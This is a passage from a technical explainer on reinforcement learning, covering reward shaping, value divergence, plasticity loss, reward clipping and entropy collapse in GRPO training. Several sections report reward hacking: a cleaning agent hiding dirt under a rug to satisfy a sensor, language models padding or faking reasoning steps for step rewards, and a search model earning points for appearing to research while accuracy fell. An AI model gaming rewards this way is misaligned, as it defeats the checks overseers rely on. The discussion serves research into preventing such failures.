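This helps explain the theorem, because enough experience can correct any first guess. It also shows that a poor potential can slow learning, because the agent has to unlearn it. Wiewiora cites earlier work on goal-seeking tasks in which starting estimates below the true values could make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with problem size. In deterministic environments, estimates that were too high kept the growth polynomial, because untried actions continued to look promising.

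The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, although a designer who already had that function would have little need to train the agent. With this potential, the shaped reward r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) averages 0 for the best action and less for any worse one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead.

Wiewiora's proof covers exact tables of values, and the equivalence may fail for neural networks. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested shaping on networks trained with PPO. The agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through the only gap in a line of lava, and it could see only a small area around itself. It received the task reward only at the goal, and stepping into lava ended the episode. Each row of the table covers ten runs. Early deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million training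 steps.

| Extra reward | Final success rate | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 23% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 53% |
| Potential from shortest safe path | 93% | 29% |
| Bonus for progress, no charge for retreat | 0% | 8% |

The last row shows the bicycle reward again, which uses the same straight-line distances as the second row but has no penalty for moving away. None of those runs learned the task, and neither did ten more in an easier grid with a wall instead of lava. An agent could collect about 2.0 by stepping back and forth between two cells, which is comparable to the return for reaching the goal.

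The best policy is the same with either potential, but only the shortest-path potential points the agent through the gap. The straight-line potential can point it directly at the lava, and did not detectably speed up learning compared with the task reward alone. The shortest-path potential's advantage was statistically borderline in these runs and clearer in a repeat with a narrower view.

### Endings and changing potentials

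The extra deaths are a side effect of how potentials have to work when episodes end. The telescoping sum leaves a remainder, γᵀΦ(s_T), which vanishes in an endless task but not in a short episode. Suppose an agent starts at a potential of 0, with a discount factor of 0.9, and has two exits one step away, worth 5 and 4. If the designer gives the better exit a potential of 0 and the worse one a potential of 3, the bonus adds 2.7 to the worse exit, so the agent takes it for a total of 6.7. Designers usually prevent this by setting the potential to zero at every state that ends an episode.

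Khabibullaev and Dandekar used potentials that started at −1 and rose to 0 at the goal. Lava also ends the episode, so its potential had to be 0 too. Halfway to the goal, at a potential of −0.5, an agent earned a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most 0.12 for a step in the right direction. The bonuses over a whole episode add up to 1 whether it ends in lava or at the goal, and only the goal brings the task reward, so the best policy still avoids lava. But an agent early in training has not yet learned what rewards come later, so the immediate bonus of 0.5 attracts it to the lava.

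In the easier grid, a different failure appeared when the agent had a narrower view. Three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten runs without shaping learned. One possible cause was a small reward for standing still. At a potential of −1, an agent that doesn't move earns 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over the 324-step time limit, ignoring discounting. Raising every potential by 1 before the end of the episode turned this reward into a small penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause is unknown.

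Designers can also revise a potential during training, as long as the bonus for arriving in a state and the later charge for leaving it use the same value. Suppose a designer raises Φ(B) from 1 to 2, and a program updates the stored bonuses for arriving at B but not the charges for leaving. A lap from A then appears to earn 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9, so the agent is again rewarded for looping. Updating both restores the cancellation, but the agent must still adapt to a reward that changes with each revision.

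Potentials that depend on history need similar care. If a potential depends on how often the agent has visited a place, the proof applies to a larger problem in which the visit counts are part of the state. Bahrpeyma cautions that when a potential depends on the learner's own estimates or stored experience, a guarantee for the larger problem doesn't imply one for the original task.

### Shaping a reward that was already wrong

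Potential-based shaping preserves the task as written, including any mistakes in it. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small grid with four patches of dirt and a sensor that counted the cells that did not look dirty. The agent could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and the sensor registered both as cleaning. A distance-based potential guided the agent to the dirt and, when it was carrying some, to the bin.

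After 500 episodes the agent scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor's count, but it had covered two patches and delivered nothing to the bin. The result comes from one layout, but the theorem predicts that shaping would not help, because covering a patch with a rug earned as much reward as delivering it to the bin. *medR* (2026) raises the same issue for medical treatment, where the basic reward is often patient survival, and argues that preserving the best policy is useful only if that reward already describes ideal care.

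### Learning the potential automatically

Designing a good potential usually requires someone who knows the task, so researchers have begun to learn potentials from data. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used a small model that can interpret images and text. The model compared pairs of pictures of a simulated robot arm and chose the one closer to the goal. A second network turned these choices into a score, which the researchers compressed to between 0 and 0.9 to keep it below the reward of 1 for success.

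Using the score as a potential sped up learning in all five main tasks, while adding it directly to the reward, as an earlier method does, interfered with learning a good policy in three of them. In two more tasks, the image model's choices were no better than chance, but agents with the potential did slightly better than agents with the goal reward alone.

Müller and Kudenko then tried a labeller that was always wrong. The agents learned more slowly at first but still learned to open a door, which fits the theorem. However, they had to find the goal by exploring while the potential pointed away from it, and in a harder task they might never have found it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which proposes potentials based on a language model's judgements, warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

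Potentials can also be derived from recorded behaviour, but the recordings can mislead if they came from a machine with better sensors than the learner, because the recorded actions then depended on information the learner lacks. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, give the example of a simulated hopping robot that loses more than half its performance when it can't sense the angle of its thigh. Their method estimates an upper limit on the value of each state, allowing for the hidden information, and uses that limit as the potential. In their tests, this worked better than no shaping and better than potentials from methods that ignore the hidden information. Wiewiora's argument gives one possible reason for using a high estimate.

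A reward function written entirely by a language model has no comparable guarantee of leaving the task unchanged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards are not differences of potentials. A bonus on every step can favour longer episodes. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which route is best.

### Scoring each step of an answer

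In a long mathematical solution, a program may be able to check the final answer without showing which step went wrong. A process reward model scores the steps separately. Lambert describes training data that label each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one way to turn the model's judgement into a reward:

rₜ = log q(step t is correct | problem and steps so far)

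where q is the model's estimated probability. A step with a 90% chance of being correct earns −0.11, and one with a 50% chance earns −0.69.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls models that score each step of a solution a direct application of potential-based shaping, and suggests using the share of valid steps so far as the potential. That holds only if the reward is the discounted change in the potential and the potential returns to zero at the end. If trainers add up the step scores instead, and every plausible step earns 0.9, a three-step solution earns 2.7 and the same solution padded to ten steps earns 9, so the model gains by adding steps. If the reward is the natural logarithm of each step's probability of being correct, and that probability is 90%, three steps total −0.32 and ten total −1.05, so the model gains by writing fewer steps.

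A true potential would remove both biases, but it would not help a method that only scores whole answers. Without discounting, the bonuses in every complete answer to a prompt add up to the same number, the negative of the prompt's potential. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels this constant. The bonuses can help only if the algorithm credits each step with the rewards that follow it.

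*Stop Summation* (2025) describes how language models behaved when trained on summed step rewards. One learned to produce the kind of thinking that scored well without solving the problem. In another case, the method of calculating advantages penalised answers with more steps, so the model learned to put everything into a single enormous step. This second problem came partly from the learning algorithm as well as from the scores.

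*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* values an answer by its weakest remaining step instead of by the sum of its step scores. If the steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, another plausible step scoring 0.9 would raise the sum from 2.0 to 2.9, but the minimum would stay at 0.2. The paper reports that using the minimum substantially reduces hacking. It doesn't show whether a score of 0.9 was deserved, however, so the paper also adds verifiable rewards. The combination was still sensitive to the proportions of the two rewards. In a run with doubled step rewards, reward and accuracy fell sharply at training step 365.

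Sources disagree about whether step-by-step rewards are easier to exploit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* rates them as harder to hack than reward models that see only the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Both can be right. Step-by-step rewards may be an improvement when they replace another learned reward model, but adding them to a reliable answer-checking program gives the model a score it can exploit.

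### Rewarding good habits only in correct answers

Designers add some extra rewards because they want the behaviour itself. For example, the designer of a search assistant may want it to base its answers on the text it finds and avoid pointless searches. These rewards change the task on purpose, so potential-based shaping is the wrong tool. The difficulty is stopping them from outweighing correctness.

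*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes small-scale attempts to add extra rewards without changing the task, using a 4-billion-parameter model. The main reward was F1, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much an answer overlaps with the reference answer. Verma added a bonus for using the retrieved text and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. By step 1,000, the model was earning points for appearing to research carefully. Its training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

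Verma's repair was to multiply the extras by a gate that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × extras

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Take a poor answer with an F1 of 0.3 and extras worth 0.6, and a good answer with an F1 of 0.8 and no extras. Simple addition gives the poor answer 0.9 and the good one 0.8. With the gate, the poor answer gets 0.40 and the good one still gets 0.8. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a similar method for programming, Posterior-GRPO, which makes the reward for reasoning depend on the result of running the code.

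Verma argues that the model can then no longer trade correctness for good habits. This is too strong, because training raises the average reward over many questions. A model that is right 80% of the time and earns no extras averages 0.80. One that is right 70% of the time and earns extras worth 0.5 averages 0.7 × (1 + 0.73 × 0.5) = 0.96, so training would favour the less accurate model. The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so a model with an F1 of 0 is not penalised for making 50 useless searches.

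The experiments leave the size of the benefit uncertain. In a later comparison, a run without the gate did worse but didn't fail, so the missing gate can't fully explain the earlier failure. Two evaluations of the same final model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. That unexplained difference is larger than the accuracy drop Verma attributes to reward hacking.

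On very hard tasks, gating also brings back the sparse rewards that shaping was meant to fix. If almost every answer is wrong, the model rarely receives the extra rewards, so they give it little guidance. In that case, Verma recommends training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

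## Why can learning diverge when the reward is correct?

Value learning can diverge even when every reward is zero and the correct value of every state is therefore zero. The agent trains each value estimate on another estimate, and raising one to match the other can raise the other as well. The next correction is then larger, although nothing the agent has observed justifies it.

### Two states and one weight

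*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with two states and one adjustable number, w. The agent values the first state at w and the second at 2w. The first state always leads to the second. All rewards are 0, so the correct w is 0.

Suppose w starts at 1, the discount factor is 0.99, the learning rate is 0.1, and training updates only the first state. The temporal-difference error is 0 + 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98. The first state looks undervalued, so w rises to 1.098. But this also raises the second state's value to 2.196, and the next error is 1.076. Each update multiplies w by

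1 + α(2γ − 1) = 1 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 1.098

After 100 updates, w is about 11,500. A lower learning rate slows the growth but can't stop it unless γ is 0.5 or less.

Updating the second state as well can prevent this divergence. Suppose the second state leads back to itself nine times out of ten and otherwise ends the episode. Each return multiplies w by 0.996. The ending multiplies it by 0.6, because the agent predicted 2w and received 0. An average episode contains one step out of the first state, nine returns and one ending, which together multiply w by 0.64. An agent that learns from whole episodes therefore brings w down to 0.

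How often training draws each state relative to the other matters as much as whether it draws both. If it draws them equally often, ten updates of each will include only one ending on average, and w will grow by 47%.

### The deadly triad

This example combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, a combination researchers call the deadly triad. Function approximation means computing the values of many states from a shared set of weights, as a neural network does, so correcting one state's value also changes others. Off-policy data is experience that differs from what the policy under evaluation would produce, either because another policy collected it or because training samples it in different proportions.

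Learning can diverge even when the model has enough weights to represent the correct values exactly. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives such an example, with seven states and no rewards, in which the estimates diverge at any learning rate.

Baird's remedy accounts for how an update changes both estimates. In the two-state example, reducing the squared error in this way multiplies w by 1 − 0.1 × 0.98², or about 0.90, so w shrinks. However, a simple form of the method can settle on the wrong values. Suppose state A leads with equal probability to B, which earns 1, or to C, which earns 0. Without discounting, the correct values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The method gives B 0.75 and C 0.25, because two errors of 0.25 have a smaller sum of squares than one error of 0.5.

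Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that ordinary temporal-difference learning converges with probability one if each estimated value is a weighted sum of fixed features and it samples states in proportion to how often the process visits them. If it samples them in other proportions, it can diverge. The proof assumes a fixed policy, so it doesn't cover an agent that changes its policy as it learns.

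They also built a nonlinear example that diverges, but called it "a warning rather than a ban" because the function was contrived and they did not know whether neural networks would behave the same way. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still cites the triad as a reason to prefer on-policy learning, but notes that on-policy training can diverge too.

Dropping any of the three ingredients limits the agent. Without function approximation, it needs a separate table entry for every state. Without bootstrapping, it must wait for final outcomes to update its estimates, and without off-policy data, it can't freely reuse old experience.

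### How often deep agents diverge

The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind trained to play Atari video games, uses all three parts of the triad. It learns Q-values with a neural network and repeatedly samples stored experience from its older policies, a practice called experience replay. DQN learned to play many of the games well, even though the triad might be expected to make it fail.

To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues ran 336 variants of DQN on 57 games, three times each. They limited every reward to between −1 and +1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Any estimate above 100 had to be wrong, and they called such cases soft divergence.

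The value estimates did not grow without limit in any run, but they passed 100 in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning. Many rose above a million and then came back down. The two-state example behaves similarly if it has a second adjustable number. Its values seem to diverge, then recover and converge to zero.

The table shows how three changes affected soft divergence in plain Q-learning.

| Change | Runs before the change | Runs after the change |
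|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 steps of real reward before bootstrapping | 94% | 21% |
| From small to larger networks | 53% | 67% |
| From uniform replay to strongly favouring surprising experience | 52% | 77% |

The first result follows from the mechanism. With ten steps, the agent adds up ten observed rewards before relying on an estimate, and it multiplies that estimate by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The third also fits, because favouring transitions with large errors makes the data more off-policy. The second was a surprise, because van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to behave more like a table with a separate entry for each state. Larger networks also produced the best scores, so choosing a network size only for stability would reduce performance.

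Runs with soft divergence usually scored worse, although some agents with estimates near 1,000 played reasonably well. An agent chooses actions by comparing estimates, so inflated estimates do little harm if their order is still correct. The runs lasted only about 20 million frames and all limited the size of rewards, so they are weak evidence of how often estimates would diverge if rewards were in the thousands.

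DQN's main protection against divergence is a target network, a copy of the value network that is refreshed only periodically. The agent bootstraps from the copy, so a correction can't immediately raise its own target. If the agent in the two-state example refreshes the copy every 100 updates, w moves from 1 towards 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and stays there until the next refresh. It still diverges, but more slowly, almost doubling in 100 updates where it previously grew 11,500-fold. On the Atari games, however, the methods that bootstrapped from a target network were the most stable of those tested.

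### The highest of several noisy estimates

Q-learning also introduces error by taking a maximum over actions. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. Q-learning uses that highest estimate as the value of the next state. With a discount factor of 0.99, it learns a value of about 1.52 for the preceding state, and the inflation spreads backwards from there. Best-of-n sampling with a noisy reward model inflates the winning answer's score in the same way.

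*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proved that estimation errors from any source can cause this overestimation, including errors from a network that has not finished learning. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose the same actions. In practice the amounts differ, so the agent may prefer an action merely because it has overestimated that action's value more.

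The remedy, Double DQN, builds on double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates. One set chooses the action and the other supplies its value. In the example with ten actions, if the errors in the two sets are independent, the second set's estimate of the chosen action averages 0, the correct value. Double DQN approximates this without training another network. The current network chooses the action, and the target network evaluates it.

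DQN overestimated values in all 49 games tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's score fell as its estimates rose sharply. Double DQN raised the median score across games from 93.5% to 114.7%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. Its score rose from 70% to 180% on Asterix but fell from 63% to 21% on Centipede.

Double DQN was much more stable, so van Hasselt and colleagues attributed the instability to overestimation rather than the deadly triad. The 2018 experiments suggest that both contribute. One variant corrected the overestimation but bootstrapped from the network being trained instead of a frozen copy, called a target network. It showed soft divergence in 33% of runs, compared with 61% for plain Q-learning, and the methods that used a target network diverged even less often.

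Double DQN only partly corrects overestimation because its target network is an old copy of the network that chooses the action, so the two tend to make the same mistakes. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that overestimation persists in Double DQN for this reason. They explicitly trained two value functions, which reduced overestimation and outperformed Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. To keep training stable, they also reused stored experience and refreshed the target networks less often, so the older remedies are still needed.

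### Limiting what the network can output

Designers can also restrict the values a network produces. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a layer to a fixed average and spread for each input, so a state can't receive a high value just because its features are large. In the two-state example, the second state's feature is twice the size of the first's. Scaling them to the same size would give both states the value w, and each update of the first would multiply w by 1 + 0.1 × (0.99 − 1) = 0.999, so the estimates would shrink towards zero. Removing the size difference does no harm here because both states are worth the same, but when states differ in value, the network needs other features to distinguish them. The weights after the normalised layer can still grow.

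With a classification loss, the network assigns a probability to each of a set of bins covering the possible values, and its estimate is the average of the bin values weighted by those probabilities. If it gives 70% to a value of 10 and 30% to a value of 20, the estimate is 13. If the bins run from −100 to 100, the estimate can't leave that range, however long training continues. A classification loss also limits the size of each correction. Under a squared-error loss, an error of 1,000 produces a gradient 1,000 times as large as an error of 1. With bins, the gradient for each output is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, so its size can't exceed 1.

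The designer has to choose the range in advance, though. If an outcome is worth 500 and the bins stop at 100, the agent can't distinguish it from one worth 100.

### Too much learning from early data

An agent's learning can stall even while its estimates stay within reasonable bounds. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that fit their first experiences so closely that they can't learn from later ones.

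One experiment used Soft Actor-Critic, a common robot-control algorithm that reuses stored data, to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one version, the agent collected 100 data points and updated its networks on them 100,000 times before normal training resumed. The agent did not recover, even after nearly a million new steps of experience.

That training setup is artificial, but a milder version of the problem appeared when the agent made nine updates per step instead of the usual one and performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its stored data to a new agent with fresh networks, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected adequate data, and the problem was how training had changed its networks. This comparison distinguishes a failure to learn from a failure to explore, such as that of the agent in the grid with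 the +5 pit.

The remedy is to reset some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the stored data. Performance drops after each reset and usually recovers within a few thousand steps. Nikishin and colleagues tested this on three algorithms. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

| Algorithm and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
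|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games with little training data | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| Soft Actor-Critic, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots controlled from images | 569 | 762 |

The uncertainty ranges overlap for Soft Actor-Critic but not for the other two algorithms. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step and made little difference in a task the agent already learned reliably. Erasing the stored data as well as resetting the networks was highly damaging. The method therefore suits agents that can keep their past experience and tolerate a temporary loss of skill, which might rule out a robot already at work.

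### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, even without an excess of early updates, a problem called loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) first demonstrated it without any reward, by training image classifiers on a long series of equally difficult tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear classifier, or worse.

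In another experiment, standard PPO trained a simulated ant to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. The ant did well until the first change and got steadily worse afterwards. PPO also failed when the friction stayed constant. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode.

The reward stayed the same throughout and had already taught the ant to walk well, so a flaw in the reward is unlikely to explain the collapse. The collapse also happened even though PPO learns mainly from fresh data rather than old experience. Most units in the ant's network had become dormant, and its weights had kept growing.

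Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, replaces a few little-used units during training. It scores each unit by a running average of

size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

and occasionally gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights. The outgoing weights start at zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already computes. A new unit would then have the lowest score and be first in line for another replacement, so the algorithm protects it for a set number of updates. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001 per update, about one unit changes every 200 updates.

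With continual backpropagation and a slight penalty on large weights, the ant kept improving throughout 50 million steps. The penalty alone reduced the collapse, but it made the weights so small that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour. Continual backpropagation alone was highly sensitive to its settings, so the ant results support using the two together. Unlike a full reset, continual backpropagation doesn't require stored data to retrain the network, so it can be used with PPO.

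Dohare and colleagues found that some popular training methods increased the loss of plasticity on image tasks. These included dropout (which randomly switches off units during training), normalisation, and the Adam optimiser (which adapts the learning rate for each weight). The effect may differ in value learning, but a method that stops value estimates from diverging may not preserve the ability to learn, and could weaken it.

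Researchers have not agreed on what causes plasticity loss. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) found that deep networks made only of linear layers don't lose plasticity, which suggests that nonlinearity is part of the problem. But these networks can represent only linear functions, so removing the nonlinearity wouldn't work for difficult tasks. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) draws on work that offers several other explanations, including dormant units and changes in the curvature of the error surface.

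### When a stabiliser changes the reward

The methods so far change how the agent learns, but DQN also stabilised training by clipping the reward itself, turning any reward above +1 into +1 and any reward below −1 into −1. Atari games differ greatly in their scoring, and larger rewards produce larger updates, so without clipping, a learning rate that suits one game can be far too high for another.

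Clipping makes learning steadier but can make the reward less accurate. It does no harm in Pong, where rewards never exceed the clipping limits. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, but clipping reduces both rewards to 1. Eating ten pellets then earns ten times the reward of eating a 1,600-point ghost, even though the pellets add only 250 points to the score. Because the clipped reward ranks these outcomes in the wrong order, it is a hackable proxy under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

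Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, proposed PopArt as a replacement. It keeps a running average μ and spread σ of the values that the network is learning to predict, and trains the network on

(target − μ) / σ

PopArt calculates a state's value as μ + σ × the network's output, where μ and σ track the mean and spread of the learning targets. Both change as the agent improves, which would normally change the values that the network's existing outputs represent. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1, and the output for some state is 3, so its value is also 3. If the agent then discovers large rewards and μ rises to 50 and σ to 100, the same output would represent 50 + 100 × 3 = 350. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer so that the output becomes −0.47, which still represents 50 − 47 = 3. The network can therefore train on numbers of a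 manageable size while larger rewards still count for more than smaller ones.

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical size of the updates in 57 games. Without clipping, it varied by a factor of more than a million between games. Clipping the rewards reduced that factor to almost 10,000, and using PopArt on the unclipped rewards reduced it to less than 100, so PopArt also stabilised the updates better. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with clipped rewards got no more reward for eating a ghost than for eating a pellet, while the agent with PopArt learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

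Across all 57 games, however, the median improvement was only 0.4 percentage points, and PopArt did at least as well as clipping in 32 of them. In Time Pilot, the agent with PopArt quickly shot a mothership to reach the next level, which brought many points at once. The agent with clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. With a discount factor of 0.99, both agents gave little weight to anything more than a dozen or so seconds ahead. Clipping happened to favour a safer strategy, which partly made up for this short-sightedness.

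*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats clipping and discounting together because each can make an agent pursue something other than the score its designers use to evaluate it. Correcting only one of them may reduce that score. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that many Atari games suit an agent that collects as many rewards as possible regardless of their size, so good Atari results are weak evidence that clipping is safe elsewhere.

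PopArt's advantage is larger when one agent learns many games at once. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent trained on all 57 games with unclipped rewards reached a median of 101% of human performance with PopArt and stayed close to 0% without it. With clipped rewards, the medians were 110% with PopArt and about 60% without it.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so any difference in the result comes from the learning process. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested the effect of reward scale this way in Catch, a simple game, using an agent that learns both a policy and a value function. The table gives the average scores from 12 runs, where 1 is close to perfect play.

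| Rewards multiplied by | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt fully corrected the problems caused by rewards that were too large. It did not help with rewards that were too small, so a designer who uses it still has to check the scale of the reward.

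## Why do language-model training runs collapse?

Training a language model with GRPO can collapse even though GRPO has no value function whose estimates could diverge. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a run in which a model with 7 billion parameters solved 60.8% of the problems in a mathematics test at step 3,600 but 0.2% at step 4,000, and never recovered. The reward was an automatic check of the answer and stayed the same throughout, so the learning process caused the collapse.

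Some researchers blame such collapses on a loss of variety in the model's answers, which leaves it with less to learn from. Others blame small numerical differences between the programs used in training.

### How success reduces variety

Suppose a model answers a question by method A 60% of the time, by method B 20% of the time, and with a wrong guess otherwise. Both methods always earn a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of +0.2 and the guess has −0.8. The model's probabilities come from scores called logits. On average, a policy-gradient update changes each logit by the choice's probability times its advantage:

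A: 0.6 × 0.2 = +0.12

B: 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.04

guess: 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16

With a learning rate of 1, the probability of A rises to 64.1% and that of the guess falls to 16.2%. B also falls, to 19.7%, even though it is never wrong. The model now succeeds more often, but its entropy has fallen from 0.95 to 0.90 nats. Further updates widen the gap between A and B. If a harder question later requires B, the model will rarely try it, so B will rarely get the successes that would make it more likely.

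Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, showed that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between how likely each choice is and how much the update raises its logit. Rewarding a choice that is already likely lowers entropy, and rewarding a rare one raises it. In their runs the covariance was mostly positive, so entropy kept falling. They also found that performance R followed entropy H closely:

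R = −a × e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. With illustrative values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, a model that starts with an entropy of 0.4 nats scores 50%, and it can't exceed 60%, its score when entropy reaches zero. By the time it has lost 73% of its entropy, it has made 77% of the possible gain. Actual training was similar. Cui and colleagues trained eleven models from four families, and in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains.

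This formula predicts a plateau rather than a collapse, because R levels off at b − a as entropy runs out and never falls.

Entropy can also decline when the reward favours no answer. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, so its entropy is 1 bit, and random sampling moves it to either 60–40 or 40–60. The average is still 50–50, but the entropy is 0.97 bits in both cases. The model draws its next samples from the shifted policy, so these losses accumulate. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, proved this for a model that trains on its own answers and receives a reward of 1 for each, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function. Their theory predicts that entropy will also fall on average when every answer receives −1, even though this penalises likely answers most often and would be expected to raise entropy.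 The predicted decline comes through rare but sharp drops, which also occurred in their experiment. Covariance therefore explains the effect of a single update, but accumulated noise can lower entropy over a long run even without a consistent push from the reward.

### When every answer gets the same mark

Low variety does particular harm in GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group of answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of eight is all correct or all wrong is

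p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

| Success rate | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 2% | 85% |
| 8.3% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

At 90%, nearly all of these groups contain only correct answers. The model has little left to learn from such problems, so these groups mainly waste computing time. At 2%, the groups contain only wrong answers, and the model gets no signal on the problems where it most needs one.

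An estimate based on the average success rate understates the share of wasted groups. Suppose a model solves half its problems 38% of the time and never solves the other half, for an average of 19%. The formula gives 18.5% wasted groups for a uniform 19% success rate, but the true share is 51%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated a share of 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates.

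They also proved that the size of GRPO's update for a problem is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The standard deviation is 0.5 when four of eight answers are correct and 0.33 when only one is, so the group with one correct answer has less effect overall, even though that answer has a large advantage. Larger groups help on hard problems but take more compute. To give 95% of the signal of an unlimited group, a group needs 11 answers on a problem that the model solves half the time and 69 on one that it solves 5% of the time.

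DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward and samples more problems to replace them. This keeps the batch full of useful comparisons, but it can't produce a correct answer to a problem that the model never solves.

### A cycle that feeds itself

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) measured how low variety and missing signals can reinforce each other. Aphale and Liu first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, on Qwen2.5-Coder, a 3-billion-parameter coding model. They trained versions with between 1 and 5.8 passes through the examples, then gave each version 400 steps of GRPO. The last column gives the highest chance, during those 400 steps, that at least one of ten attempts at a problem was correct.

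| Passes through the examples | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Success rate before GRPO | Peak success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The version that scored best before GRPO did worst during it, so the usual practice of starting from the highest-scoring version would have chosen the worst one. Aphale and Liu attribute this to a cycle that starts when long imitation lowers entropy and the model writes nearly identical answers. These get identical rewards, which give no training signal, so the model stagnates and its answers become even less varied. In the 5.8-pass version, the success rate fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200, by which point about 85% of groups gave no training signal.

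The missing signal explains why the model's success rate stayed low better than it explains why the rate fell. A model that received no signal would stop changing, so something else must have caused the fall. Aphale and Liu suggest weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and leftover momentum in the optimiser, but they didn't test either one separately. The model also partly recovered after step 200, with its chance of success in ten attempts rising from 17.6% to 33.1%, still well below its earlier peak of 52.7%.

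By contrast, all four versions of a second coding model, DeepSeek-Coder, improved slightly. They started with success rates between 35% and 41%, and at those rates at most about 3% of groups would be uniform. This fits the explanation, but the two models also differ in size and family.

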